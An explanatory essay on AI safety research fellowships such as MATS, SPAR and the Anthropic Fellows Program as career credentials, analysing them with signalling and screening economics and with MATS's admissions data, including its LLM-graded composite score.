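# AI safety fellowships as a credential for research careers

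## The fellowships and what a fellow leaves with

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term research programme in which someone new to AI safety works on a project under an experienced researcher and, if things go well, moves on to a job in the field. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers experiments on language models, mathematical theory, computer security, and the rules that governments might set. The fellowships last from nine weeks to five months and grant no degree, but most pay their fellows.

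People admitted to a fellowship are called fellows, and the researcher who supervises a fellow's project is the mentor. Some fellows hold a doctorate and others have not finished a first degree, but they can all list the same fellowship on their CVs afterwards. Whether it can substitute for a degree depends first on what the fellowship involved.

Three programmes show how the format grew. AI Safety Camp started in 2018 and had completed ten editions when it raised money for its twelfth in early 2026. MATS started in late 2021, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, and has since taken in 631 people. Its name was originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which is why its older texts call fellows "scholars". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with a first cohort in March 2025. By 2026 it counted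 more than 200 fellows.

### One applicant's route through MATS

Suppose a software engineer wants to join the winter 2027 cohort of MATS in the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on machine-learning models. By 6 September 2026 she submits a general application with her background, two answers of 200 to 600 words, the names of two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. If she passes that stage, MATS gives her one or two standardised assessments of technical skill and "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. The coding assessment takes three to five hours.

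She chooses whom to work with only after that. MATS divides its places into streams, each run by one mentor or a small group of mentors with a shared research agenda, and the mentors pick their own fellows. She ranks the streams she wants and answers the application questions for each. In October and early November the mentors read the applications, often interview applicants or give them a work test, and then rank them. A matching process combines the two sets of rankings, and offers go out in November. Most applicants get none. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the cohorts of 2025 and early 2026, compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. That seems right, since a fellow's experience depends heavily on the mentor.

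The research phase runs for twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, in Berkeley or London. The fellow and mentor settle the project's scope in the first weeks. After that, if the 2025 rules still apply, they meet for at least an hour a week and exchange messages more often. The fellow also has a research manager from MATS's staff, who checks in regularly, helps when the project stalls and can advise on careers or conference submissions. There are two milestones. The first was a project proposal or research plan in past cohorts, according to MATS in January 2026. The second is a poster at a closing symposium attended by people from the wider AI safety community.

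Then she can apply for the extension, a further six to twelve months of research with a stipend. The decision depends on her mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones. In 2025 fellows had to find outside funding for this phase, but MATS now pays for it. According to MATS's winter 2027 announcement, more than 80% of those who apply for an extension get one. MATS estimated in January 2026 that the extension made up about 60% of all the time its fellows spent in the programme.

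After that she looks for a job. No post comes attached to the fellowship, though a research manager can help with applications.

### The main programmes compared

Other fellowships follow the same outline with different amounts of time and money. AI Safety Camp is online and part-time. Volunteers propose projects and, if the camp accepts their proposals, choose their own teams. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with mentors for remote projects. It belongs to Kairos, which works to build up the AI safety field.

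Full-time programmes cluster in Berkeley and London. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts fellows into teams of three or four, and each team has to write a paper. Constellation's Astra Fellowship is based at a research centre in Berkeley and has separate streams for experiments and for strategy and governance. It also offers placement services, and Constellation expects many fellows to join organisations that take part in the programme.

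The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the longest-established organisation offering fellowships for policy work, and it currently offers the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Cambridge ERA:AI takes fellows in governance, technical governance and technical safety. Pivotal also covers both policy and technical work, with mentors from GovAI and technical laboratories.

| Programme | Host | Length | Pay | Place | Entry level | Size |
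|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | MATS Research, a nonprofit | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months' extension | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Berkeley, London | Undergraduates to senior professionals | 631 alumni; three cohorts a year |
| AI Safety Camp | AI Safety Camp | 3 months, about 10 hours a week | No stipend funds when the 2026 edition opened | Online | Newcomers; project leads need research experience | 27 public projects in the 11th edition |
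| SPAR | Kairos | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Unpaid | Remote | No research experience required | 130+ projects in spring 2026 |
| LASR Labs | LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food and flights | London | No fixed requirement | – |
| Astra | Constellation | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Berkeley | No AI safety experience required | – |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | 4 months | Stipend, amount set in the job advertisement | – | No PhD, papers or machine-learning experience required | 200+ fellows since early 2025 |
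| Winter Fellowship | GovAI | 3 months | £12,000 salary | London | No strict degree requirement | – |
| ERA:AI | Cambridge ERA:AI | 10 weeks | Paid | Cambridge, UK | Aspiring researchers, including PhD students | – |
| Pivotal | Pivotal | 9 weeks, up to 6 months' extension | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | London | Fellows and senior fellows | About 25 in summer 2026 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The sizes are not strictly comparable, because some programmes count people and others count projects. The terms change quickly. MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks in summer 2026 and offers $19,200 for twelve weeks in winter 2027. Its first autumn cohort, between those two, lasts ten weeks and pays $5,000 a month.

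These fellowships differ most in hours. At the low end, SPAR takes five hours a week over three months, or about 65 hours in total. MATS takes 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, or 480 hours, and a twelve-month extension adds roughly two thousand more. SPAR also calls itself a research fellowship, so an employer who sees "AI safety fellowship" on a CV and doesn't know the programmes can't tell which of these it was.

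The stated entry requirements across the table look similarly low, but they aren't a complete guide to what applicants need. Introducing his interview with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, the host Nathan Labenz said that MATS in practice requires some tangible research output. MATS advises applicants to get research experience first, for instance at SPAR. Some people do, such as Naci Cankaya, a former fellow featured on the MATS site, who worked under a SPAR mentor as well as a MATS one. The programmes therefore partly form a ladder, with the unpaid ones nearer the bottom, and someone who finishes MATS may already have had another fellowship on their CV when they applied.

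Courses and coding bootcamps differ from fellowships, although the same people often do both. A bootcamp teaches what is already known, whereas a fellow is supposed to find out something new. In its advice to applicants, MATS lists SPAR under research experience and lists ARENA and ML4Good, as bootcamps, under technical skills. ML4Good's bootcamps last eight days and train people who want to move into AI safety work. The distinction is not strict, since full-time fellowships also hold seminars and workshops, and AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* for its eleventh edition describes the camp as mainly a training programme in which people learn by doing. It still matters for hiring, because a fellowship normally produces a piece of work that an employer can read, while a bootcamp provides a list of topics covered.

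### What a fellow holds at the end

The first thing is the line on the CV, with the name of the programme and usually that of the mentor.

The second is the project. LASR Labs tells applicants that it gives them a published result and evidence of research ability to help them move into a full-time job. SPAR describes the concrete work as a strong signal for future opportunities. At launch, Anthropic aimed for each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. By 2026, a little over 65% of its fellows had published work from the fellowship, though some of the rest may still have been writing. Papers also vary in how much they show about each contributor. If four people at LASR Labs write one together, a reader can't tell from the paper alone who had the idea and who fixed the code.

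The third thing a fellow leaves with is a mentor who has watched them work for months and can act as a reference. MATS takes up references for some of its own applicants and GovAI checks them in its final round, so a mentor's reference already counts when a fellow applies for the next programme. When the MATS executive team decided on extensions in 2025, it also asked for the mentor's endorsement and usually deferred to it.

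The fourth thing a fellow leaves with is contacts, which former fellows mention often. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a London organisation for technical alignment work, credits MATS with Apollo's existence. He says founders have to know and trust each other, and the programme let them see one another's research before committing. Johannes Treutlein, now at Anthropic, calls MATS a matchmaker between him and his mentor, Evan Hubinger. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, say they first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, later their colleague, at Astra. The programmes chose these testimonials for their recruitment pages, so they show that fellows can make such contacts but not how often they do.

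In practice the four come together. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023, also under Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. The resulting paper, on steering the behaviour of the language model Llama 2, won an award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing, and she joined Anthropic as a research scientist. Anthropic may have hired her because of the paper, her mentor's opinion, or the fact that people there already knew her. These reasons are very hard to separate from the outside.

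These fellowships have no obvious counterpart to a degree certificate. In describing their programmes, MATS, AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs, Constellation and GovAI mention no certificate, grade or published pass mark, and name no accrediting body. Any of them might still issue a certificate, but one that the issuer does not advertise is unlikely to impress an employer. MATS is a registered charity, but this is a tax status and involves no judgement of its teaching. Despite its address, it is also independent of the University of California, Berkeley, and it told its 2025 applicants that they would not get student cards. The EA Forum, a discussion site, attached an automatic summary to MATS's guide for applicants. The summary lists people who want credentials among those the programme suits poorly, but it deserves only a little weight because it was machine-written.

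Fellowships do require fellows to produce work. MATS asks for the research plan and the symposium presentation. A 2025 notice on the Effective Altruism website, *Mentor*, lists a compulsory midterm report and final report for SPAR. OpenAI's new safety fellowship expects a substantial output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. But requiring fellows to submit work does not set a standard for its quality. The closest thing to an examination is the double-blind review for the MATS extension. Fellows who pass and stay for a year can list the longer dates on a CV, but four in five applicants succeed, so the review is not very selective. Conferences provide stricter outside review. LASR Labs reports three papers at the main 2025 conference of NeurIPS, one of the leading venues in machine learning, but the reviewers there assessed the papers rather than the fellows.

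One programme, AI Safety Camp, states in writing that people who want to lead a research project need previous research experience, and that either a first year of a PhD or a completed fellowship is enough. The fellowship can be MATS, PIBBSS (another research programme in the field) or an earlier AI Safety Camp. Other research experience can also qualify. The project lead role is part-time and came with no guaranteed stipend.

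## What it means for a qualification to work like a degree

A degree can help someone get a job in several ways. The most familiar is that students learn things. Economists call this the human capital view and associate it mainly with Gary Becker, who treated education as an investment in a worker's later output. Burdett (1976), in *The Testing and Sorting Functions of Higher Education*, summarizes the view as saying that colleges improve students' talents and so make them more productive. These talents needn't be academic. In a 1973 paper quoted in Bryan Caplan's *What Arrow Said* (Econlib, 2012), the economist Kenneth Arrow also counted punctuality and getting along with others as human capital, if college really teaches them.

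A degree can also be evidence of something that was already true when the student enrolled. In the signalling account, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), able people choose to get a degree because it is easier for them than for others, and employers learn from that choice. In Arrow's screening account, the college admits some people and fails some before graduation, and employers learn from its decisions. Arrow described a college that teaches nothing useful, but said he didn't believe real colleges were like that. He thought professional schools and undergraduate science courses clearly teach skills the market values, and was less sure about the liberal arts.

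Finally, a law or an employer's rule may require the degree. A hospital can't hire a surgeon without a medical qualification, however skilled she is. The closest equivalent for fellowships is AI Safety Camp's entry rule for project leads, which a completed fellowship satisfies.

A medical degree probably helps in all these ways at once. These benefits are worth considering separately for fellowships, because a fellow who gets a job through what she learned has benefited from the fellowship even if no employer cares about its name.

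### Spence's condition in numbers

Spence considered an employer who can't see how good an applicant is before hiring. The employer can see some things that the applicant can't change, such as age, and others that she can change by spending money or effort, such as education. Spence used the word "signal" only for the things she can change.

Suppose an able worker is worth 160 to an employer and a less able one 100, in thousands of dollars over some fixed period. Employers believe that everyone with a certain qualification is able, so they pay holders 160 and everyone else 100, a premium of 60. Counting time and misery as well as fees, the qualification costs an able person 20 and a less able person 80. The able person gains 60 − 20 = 40 by getting it. The less able person would lose 80 − 60 = 20, so he doesn't get it. Employers then find that the holders they hire are able, and they keep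 paying the premium.

This works only while the premium lies between the two costs. If able workers were worth 190, the premium would rise to 90, the less able would gain 10 by getting the qualification too, and employers would end up with a mix. If the qualification cost everybody 20, everybody would get it and employers would learn nothing. Spence therefore requires the cost to fall as ability rises. In his example the premium is 1, and *y* units of education cost a less able person *y* and an able person *y*/2. The level of education that employers ask for, *y\**, must then satisfy 1 < *y\** < 2. Every level in that range separates the two groups equally well, but higher levels cost the able more.

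The condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, if education were available only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not deter the less able, and three would cost the more able more than the premium they would earn.

Spence also showed that a qualification can become compulsory in practice without giving employers any information about workers. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of workers worth 160 and 100, the qualification might cost the able 10 and the less able 25. If employers assume that anyone without it is less able, they pay those workers 100 and pay holders the average, 130. Both groups are then better off getting it, so everyone does. It no longer distinguishes between them, but anyone who skips it loses 30 in pay. Employers' demand for a degree or fellowship is therefore weak evidence that it helps them tell candidates apart.

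### Who does the sorting in a fellowship

Spence's model fits fellowships badly, mainly because most of them pay. For many applicants the cost in Spence's sense is below zero, so both the more and the less able would like a place. Applying takes some hours of essays and tests, which seems too little to deter many people. Applicants miss out because the mentors pick someone else. An employer therefore learns rather more from MATS's decision to admit someone than from her wish to attend, which is weak evidence of her ability.

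An experienced engineer gives up a large salary while she is at MATS, whereas an undergraduate on summer break gives up very little. If better engineers earn more, a fellowship costs more productive people more, which is the reverse of what Spence's theory requires. Her sacrifice could still show how much she cares about AI safety. Spence pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may depend on one kind of capability and not another. The unpaid programmes, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, are the best candidates for signalling this commitment.

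A defender of the model could reasonably count the preparation as part of the signalling cost. Spence allowed education to have many dimensions, including grades, recommendations and the institution attended, and an able person probably needs less effort to write an application that a MATS mentor will accept. But this holds only if mentors can tell strong applications from weak ones, so the employer still relies on their judgement.

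Arrow's screening model puts that judgement at the centre. His college filters people twice, at admission and at graduation. Write *z* for a person's productivity, which nobody can observe directly, and *r* for their school record. The college admits everyone whose record is at least *r₀*. In Burdett's summary of Arrow, admission conveys information if

E[*z* | *r* ≥ *r₀*] > E[*z*],

that is, if entrants are on average more productive than school leavers in general. Graduation conveys something further if

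E[*z* | *r* ≥ *r₀*, graduated] > E[*z* | *r* ≥ *r₀*],

so that graduates are on average more productive than entrants.

Burdett objected that a college can meet both conditions without finding out anything new about its students. In his example, three equal groups of school leavers have records of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and each person's productivity is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below their record. The college admits the top two groups, and each student graduates with a probability equal to their record. Average productivity is 0.5 for all school leavers, 0.55 for entrants and about 0.555 for graduates. (Burdett's paper prints slightly different averages for entrants and graduates, but these follow from his fractions.) Both filters appear to work because the average rises at each stage. Within each group, however, who graduates is random, so an employer who had seen the school records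 would learn nothing more from the diplomas.

Burdett called this sorting, and reserved "testing" for a college that creates new information, meaning that E[*z* | *r*, graduated] > E[*z* | *r*] for at least some record *r*. If the same college adds a final exam that the most productive students always pass and most of the others fail, a graduate with a record of 0.6 has an expected productivity of 0.667 instead of 0.6.

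By this definition, MATS does some testing before the fellowship begins, because its coding assessments, interviews and work tests can reveal things that aren't on an applicant's CV. How well they predict research performance is an empirical question. It is less clear that finishing the fellowship tests anything. If everyone who starts also finishes, then finishers and entrants are the same people, the two sides of Arrow's second condition are equal, and finishing adds no information beyond admission, however able the fellows are.

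An outside body that only sorts applicants can still be useful. Burdett noted that employers may prefer to pay someone else to collect information about applicants if collecting it in bulk is cheaper. A small safety organisation might reasonably value MATS having already read the applications.

Fellowships can tell employers more about individuals than the college in Arrow's model does. Arrow's employers have "very good statistical information but nothing more". They know how graduates do on average, but can't work out what any one graduate contributes, even after hiring them. A mentor who has met a fellow every week for three months knows a lot about that individual, and an employer can phone the mentor. The programme's decision to admit someone provides the sort of information a degree does, while the mentor's opinion is more like a reference from a previous job.

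### Substitutes and complements

Asking whether a fellowship can substitute for a degree mixes up two questions: whether employers can learn the same things about a candidate from either one, and whether a fellowship is enough by itself.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, give an exact answer to the first. Let *V₀* be the value of the employer's best decision when she knows nothing about an applicant's qualifications. Let *V_D* be its value when she knows whether the applicant has a degree, *V_F* when she knows whether he has done a fellowship, and *V_DF* when she knows both. The two signals are substitutes if

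*V_F* − *V₀* ≥ *V_DF* − *V_D*,

which means that news about the fellowship is worth no more to an employer who already knows about the degree than to one who doesn't. They are complements if the inequality runs the other way.

With *V₀* at 0, *V_D* at 10 and *V_F* at 8, the fellowship adds 8 by itself. If knowing both is worth 13, the fellowship adds only 3 on top of the degree, so the two are substitutes. If knowing both is worth 25, it adds 15, so they are complements.

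Börgers and colleagues illustrate substitutes with two advisers who draw on the same sources and say the same thing. They illustrate complements with a weather forecast and information about how good the forecaster is, which is useless without the forecast but makes the forecast more useful. A mentor's recommendation works much like the forecast, because it is more useful to an employer who knows how good a judge the mentor is.

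The full definition is so strict that many pairs of signals are neither complements nor substitutes, because the inequality has to hold in every possible decision. In the simplest setting, with two states of the world and two possible readings of each signal, complements require what Börgers and colleagues call meaning reversal. Two readings that are each good news separately have to be bad news together, which is true of few pairs of qualifications.

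For hiring, it makes more sense to ask whether two qualifications are substitutes or complements for one employer filling one post, and the answer can change with the post. *Informational Substitutes*, a 2017 paper, shows how with a pair of signals that each have two parts. The first part of either signal fully reveals one fact, so having both adds nothing. The second parts give information about another fact only when combined. The signals are substitutes if the decision depends mainly on the first fact, and complements if it depends mainly on the second. A degree and a fellowship could easily be substitutes for a coding job, where both show that the person can program, and complements for a job that needs both deep mathematics and a knowledge of AI safety.

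A fellowship and a degree can be substitutes in the technical sense, if they overlap heavily, without a fellowship being enough by itself. Suppose an employer interviews anyone she thinks has more than a 50% chance of doing well. She gives an applicant with neither qualification a 20% chance, one with only a degree 60%, and one with only a fellowship 40%. The applicant with only a fellowship doesn't get an interview, even if the two qualifications overlap heavily. A fellowship suffices in place of a degree only if the employer would treat an applicant with only a fellowship the same as a similar applicant with a degree.

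### What finishing is worth in itself

Economists have studied whether finishing a course raises earnings more than attending most of it. They call the jump in earnings at completion a sheepskin effect, after the material of old diplomas. Early researchers inferred who had a degree from years of education, which is unreliable because many students don't finish in the standard time. Jaeger and Page (1996), in *Degrees matter*, used US survey data from 1991 and 1992 that recorded both years and diplomas, and their estimates of the effects of finishing high school and college were substantially larger than those based on years alone.

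*On the size of sheepskin effects* (Mora Rodriguez and Muro, 2015) pooled 122 studies from around the world and found that a high school diploma raises wages by nearly 8%. It also found publication bias that inflates this figure, but according to a working-paper version, the effect stays statistically significant after allowing for the bias.

Most researchers take the extra pay for finishing a degree as support for signalling, but Caplan sets out a rival reading in an Econlib post. A course may be of little use until it is complete, just as a car is barely drivable until it has all four tyres. If so, people who finish earn more because they can do more. Comparing people with equal years of schooling also doesn't hold ability constant. In *Interpreting Sheepskin Effects in the Returns to Education*, Flores-Lagunes and Light argue that the most able students graduate fastest, and they find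 that among American degree-holders wages fall as years of schooling rise.

Damon Clark and Paco Martorell found a way around these problems. Some US states require students to pass a standardised exit exam to get a high school diploma. Students who just pass and students who just fail should be nearly identical on average, in ability and in what they have learned, but only those who pass get the diploma. Any difference in their later earnings should therefore come from the diploma itself. In their working paper, *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Martorell and Clark, 2010), they used linked education and earnings records from Florida and Texas and estimated that the diploma has little effect on earnings. They could rule out a gain of 8% in each state, and of more than 5 or 6% with the two combined. The version published under the same title in the *Journal of Political Economy*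 (Clark and Martorell, 2014) again reports little evidence of a signalling effect.

The 2010 estimates don't rule out a 4% gain in earnings from the diploma, which would still matter to the person earning it. They do rule out a gain as large as the raw earnings gap between people with and without a diploma, or as large as the adjusted gaps in earlier research. This is good evidence that much of the diploma's apparent value came from differences between the two groups of people.

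It is uncertain how far this applies to fellowships. A high school diploma is the most common credential in the United States, while few people have done an AI safety fellowship, so an employer may pay more attention to one. But an employer who can read a fellow's paper and speak to her mentor has less need to rely on the fact that she finished. The same method would also work less well for fellowships. People narrowly miss a fellowship at admission, before any training, so comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff would measure the effects of the training, the project and the contacts along with the name on the CV.

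### Five tests

A fellowship works like a degree to the extent that the following are true of it:

1. Strangers can read it. An employer who has never dealt with the programme or the mentor can tell roughly what a finisher is able to do.
2. Employers other than the host accept it. A company that hires its own former fellows has watched them work for months, so it doesn't need the credential.
3. It suffices without a degree. Employers treat a finisher who has no degree, or no doctorate where they usually want one, as they would a similar applicant who has it.
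4. Finishing counts beyond being admitted. Employers think better of someone who finished than of an equally promising person who only got an offer.
5. It certifies a common standard. All finishers have cleared the same bar, whoever their mentor was.

Ordinary degrees don't clearly pass all of these either. The exit-exam results cast doubt on whether high school diplomas pass the fourth, and a doctorate's quality depends a good deal on the supervisor and the department. It would be unfair to hold fellowships to a standard that universities don't meet. But it does count against fellowships that the label "AI safety fellowship" covers such different amounts of work that strangers can't easily tell what it means, and that the programmes publish no pass mark.

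The third test is the hardest to check. In Spence's model, employers correct their beliefs by hiring people and seeing how they do. An employer who believes that people without degrees can't do the job never hires any, so she never learns whether she is wrong. So if an organisation has no fellows without degrees, it could be because they aren't good enough or because nobody there has tried hiring one.

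### Three hard cases

Someone who turns down an offer from MATS to take another job has passed the same assessments as the people who accepted. She has no project, mentor's reference or new contacts from the fellowship, but if employers care mainly about selection, her offer letter should be worth nearly as much to them as a completed fellowship. If people like her did as well afterwards as those who accepted, that would suggest the fellowship adds little to a career beyond the selection. The comparison would need some care, because people who turn down offers often have something better to go to.

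A fellow may finish the program but have a mentor who won't recommend him. With a degree, this would do him little harm, since a graduate whose supervisor disliked him is still a graduate. With a fellowship, the effect depends on who is hiring. An employer outside the field sees a completed fellowship on his CV and may never think to ask the mentor. An employer inside the field asks, gets an awkward silence, and may end up thinking less of him than of an applicant who never did a fellowship. The mentor's silence then comes close to reversing the fellowship's meaning, turning a good line on the CV into a bad one. If informed employers usually behave this way, the mentor's recommendation is the real credential, and the fellowship fails the fifth test among the employers who understand it best.

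The third case is a woman with a doctorate in machine learning who does a fellowship and then joins a safety team. A programme can truthfully count her as a success, but no one can tell from her job whether a fellowship suffices without a degree, because she had one. The doctorate and the fellowship might be complements, if the first showed that she could do research and the second showed that she knew and cared about AI safety. Or the doctorate alone might have got her the job. Finding out would require comparing her with similar people who have a doctorate but no fellowship, and with fellows who have no doctorate. Neither comparison is possible with a single placement rate for all fellows.

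## How fellowships choose, and how well the choice predicts performance

A fellowship's selectivity is the share of applicants it admits. The validity of its choice is how much better the people it picks do than the people it turned down would have done. A fellowship that filled its places by lottery could still turn away 94% of applicants, but an employer would learn nothing about a person from their offer. Only validity gives an employer a reason to care about admission, and it is much harder to measure than selectivity because nobody sees the rejected applicants do the same research.

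The evidence on how MATS chooses fellows, and how well those choices predict performance, comes from MATS (2026), a website of 31 short analyses generated on 10 May 2026. The site is unsigned, has not been peer reviewed, and is hosted on a general service rather than MATS's own domain. Its text contains stray references to "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, which programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did much of the work. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables beside it, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

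Even so, MATS staff very probably produced it. One page, MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, credits someone called Sanyu with rerunning part of the grading, and he runs the application process, according to the MATS staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*. The outline also matches MATS's *Summer 2026*, an admissions page that lists 120 fellows, 100 mentors and several stages of selection. But that page omits the numbers that matter most here, the applicant count and the validity figures.

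### Who got into MATS in summer 2026

MATS streams used to read their own applications. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, describes a quick first form and then, weeks later, a list of 18 mentors, ten of whom had set their own questions. For summer 2026, MATS added central screening before the streams' review. A large language model (LLM) first screened out applicants clearly below a minimum standard. LLM graders then scored the remaining applications against written rubrics, and those scores largely determined which applicants the streams would see. Applicants could not use LLMs to write any part of an application unless a particular test allowed it.

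The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Heard further from at least one stream, for instance with an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
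| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The rubric scores removed the most people, cutting 1,187 before the streams reviewed anyone. The streams then ranked 23.5% of those they saw, though the page's commentary gives about 30%, which doesn't match its own table. The 63 people who were ranked by at least one mentor but got no offer went on a waiting list, one for every two people who got an offer.

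About 6.4% of applicants who chose the empirical track got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the same person may be counted in more than one of these rates.

The overall acceptance rate has probably fallen. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rose from 878 for cohort 7 to 2,210 for cohort 10 (summer 2026). Mentors rated 76 fellows in cohort 7, equal to 8.7% of applicants, and the same calculation gives a little over 7% for cohorts 8 and 9. The comparison is rough because these figures count participants, while the 5.7% counts offers.

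The admission rate can fall without the standard of fellows rising if more people with little chance of a place apply. MATS told summer 2026 applicants that the general form should take one to two hours, so such people lost little by trying.

This also makes admission rates a poor way to compare programmes. We can't calculate rates from the sizes given earlier for other fellowships without knowing how many people applied. Even then, a programme that requires a long work sample up front and takes 15% of its applicants could easily have a higher standard than MATS. MATS's rate is 5.7% of everyone who submitted the form but 15.7% of those who reached the streams, and it could accurately quote either figure on a recruitment page.

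### The composite score

In the empirical track, the rubric grades went into a composite score between 0 and 4:

composite = 0.50 × *m* × RS + 0.35 × TE + 0.15 × SS

TE = 0.50 × MLE + 0.30 × SWE + 0.20 × Math

RS stands for research skills, TE for technical execution and SS for soft skills. Technical execution is an average of machine-learning engineering (MLE), software engineering (SWE) and mathematics. The multiplier *m* is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams she applies to, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant.

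Take an invented applicant with 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.3, which contributes 0.35 × 2.3 = 0.805. Soft skills contribute 0.45. The rest depends on her research:

- direct: 0.50 × 1.0 × 3 = 1.50, for a composite of about 2.76
- adjacent: 0.50 × 0.85 × 3 = 1.275, for a composite of 2.53
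- distant: 0.50 × 0.60 × 3 = 0.90, for a composite of about 2.16

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives an average score of 2.46 for empirical applicants who reached the streams and 1.78 for nearly all the others. Her score is above the first average if her research is direct or adjacent. If it is distant, her score is somewhere in the middle, and whether she advances depends on the other applicants' scores, because only about the top 600 advanced.

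Moving from direct to distant relevance would lower her score by 0.60, whereas raising her machine-learning engineering rating from 2 to a perfect 4 would add only 0.35. Someone who has done excellent research in chemistry, for example, would presumably count as distant and would need higher ratings in other areas to make up the difference.

The policy tracks use a different rubric, which replaces technical execution with analytical communication and has separate criteria for relevance to policy and relevance to technical work.

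### Predicting whom the streams want

MATS has evidence on whether the composite score predicts which applicants mentors will pick. In May 2026 it had no evidence on whether the score predicts which fellows will do good research, because mentors had not yet rated the summer fellows.

The usual measure of how well a score predicts which applicants streams rank is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

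MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical applicants. That figure is largely circular, because applicants with low composite scores usually never reached the streams and so could not be ranked by them. Among the 791 people with applications to streams, the AUC falls to 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.72. (The funnel page counts 638 empirical applicants at this stage, evidently on a narrower definition.) Within this group, a mentor-approved applicant has a higher composite score than a rejected one about two times in three. That is better than guessing, but too weak to justify hiring or rejecting someone on the score alone.

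MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports AUCs of 0.71 for the policy score and 0.75 for the technical governance score. Both cover everyone who chose the track, so they should be compared with the flattering 0.82.

The precise weights in the formula appear to matter very little. MATS chose them by judgement, and its *Are the composite weights right?* tested alternatives on 480 applicants. The official weights give an AUC of 0.674, and weighting all five grades equally gives 0.675. Weights fitted to the streams' actual choices reach 0.710, but the confidence intervals overlap. The fitted weights give machine-learning engineering zero weight, which is odd for a track built around experiments on machine-learning models, though it may be an accident of how closely the engineering grades correlate.

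The site also recommends a hard floor that would hide from streams anyone in the bottom 30 or 40% of composites at their stage, on the grounds that such applicants are almost never ranked. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of applicants in the lowest four tenths, from the bottom up, compared with 38% in the highest tenth. By these figures, a floor at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people in the table whom streams ranked. Some of those 32 may have reached the streams by a special route and not on their score, but the floor would have excluded them too.

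The LLM's advice to individual streams looks even weaker. It recommended advancing or rejecting each applicant to each stream. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* emphasises that the LLM recommended advancing 97.7% of the people whom streams went on to rank, but it recommended advancing in 8,340 of all 9,143 cases. Streams ranked 3.0% of the applicants it recommended advancing, compared with 2.8% of all applicants, so an ordinary "advance" carried almost no information. They ranked 5.9% of those given a "strong advance", but even that higher rate may partly reflect the LLM's influence, since streams could read its advice before deciding.

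Neel Nanda, who mentors a stream in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), instead chooses fellows by trial. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list announcement, offered about 32 candidates a five-week online programme from which he would pick a smaller group for MATS. Fourteen of his trainees who also appear in the regular process had fallen short at the rubric stage, but streams ranked 8 of them anyway. Nanda himself may have done most of that ranking. The five weeks of work may have revealed ability that the rubric missed, or he may just value different things than the people who wrote it.

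Streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants whom the rubric screened out, but they followed up on only 11 of them, so this isn't evidence that the rubric was right. Like the employers in Spence's model, MATS can't observe how people it never takes would have performed.

### Predicting how fellows perform

MATS can compare what it knew about applicants in cohorts 7, 8 and 9 with what mentors later thought of them. The best-known result concerns CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that applicants took in all three rounds. MATS reports the figures in *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*.

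| Cohort | AUC of the coding test for admission | Correlation of the coding test with mentors' ratings | Share of variation in ratings explained by all application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) |

The test predicts admission fairly well, but admitted fellows with high scores get no better ratings than those with low scores. Three correlations compare fellows' rank on the test with their rank in the ratings, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Each is imprecise because it covers so few people, but pooling them gives roughly −0.09, with a margin of about 0.15 either way. A strong positive relationship among admitted fellows is therefore very unlikely.

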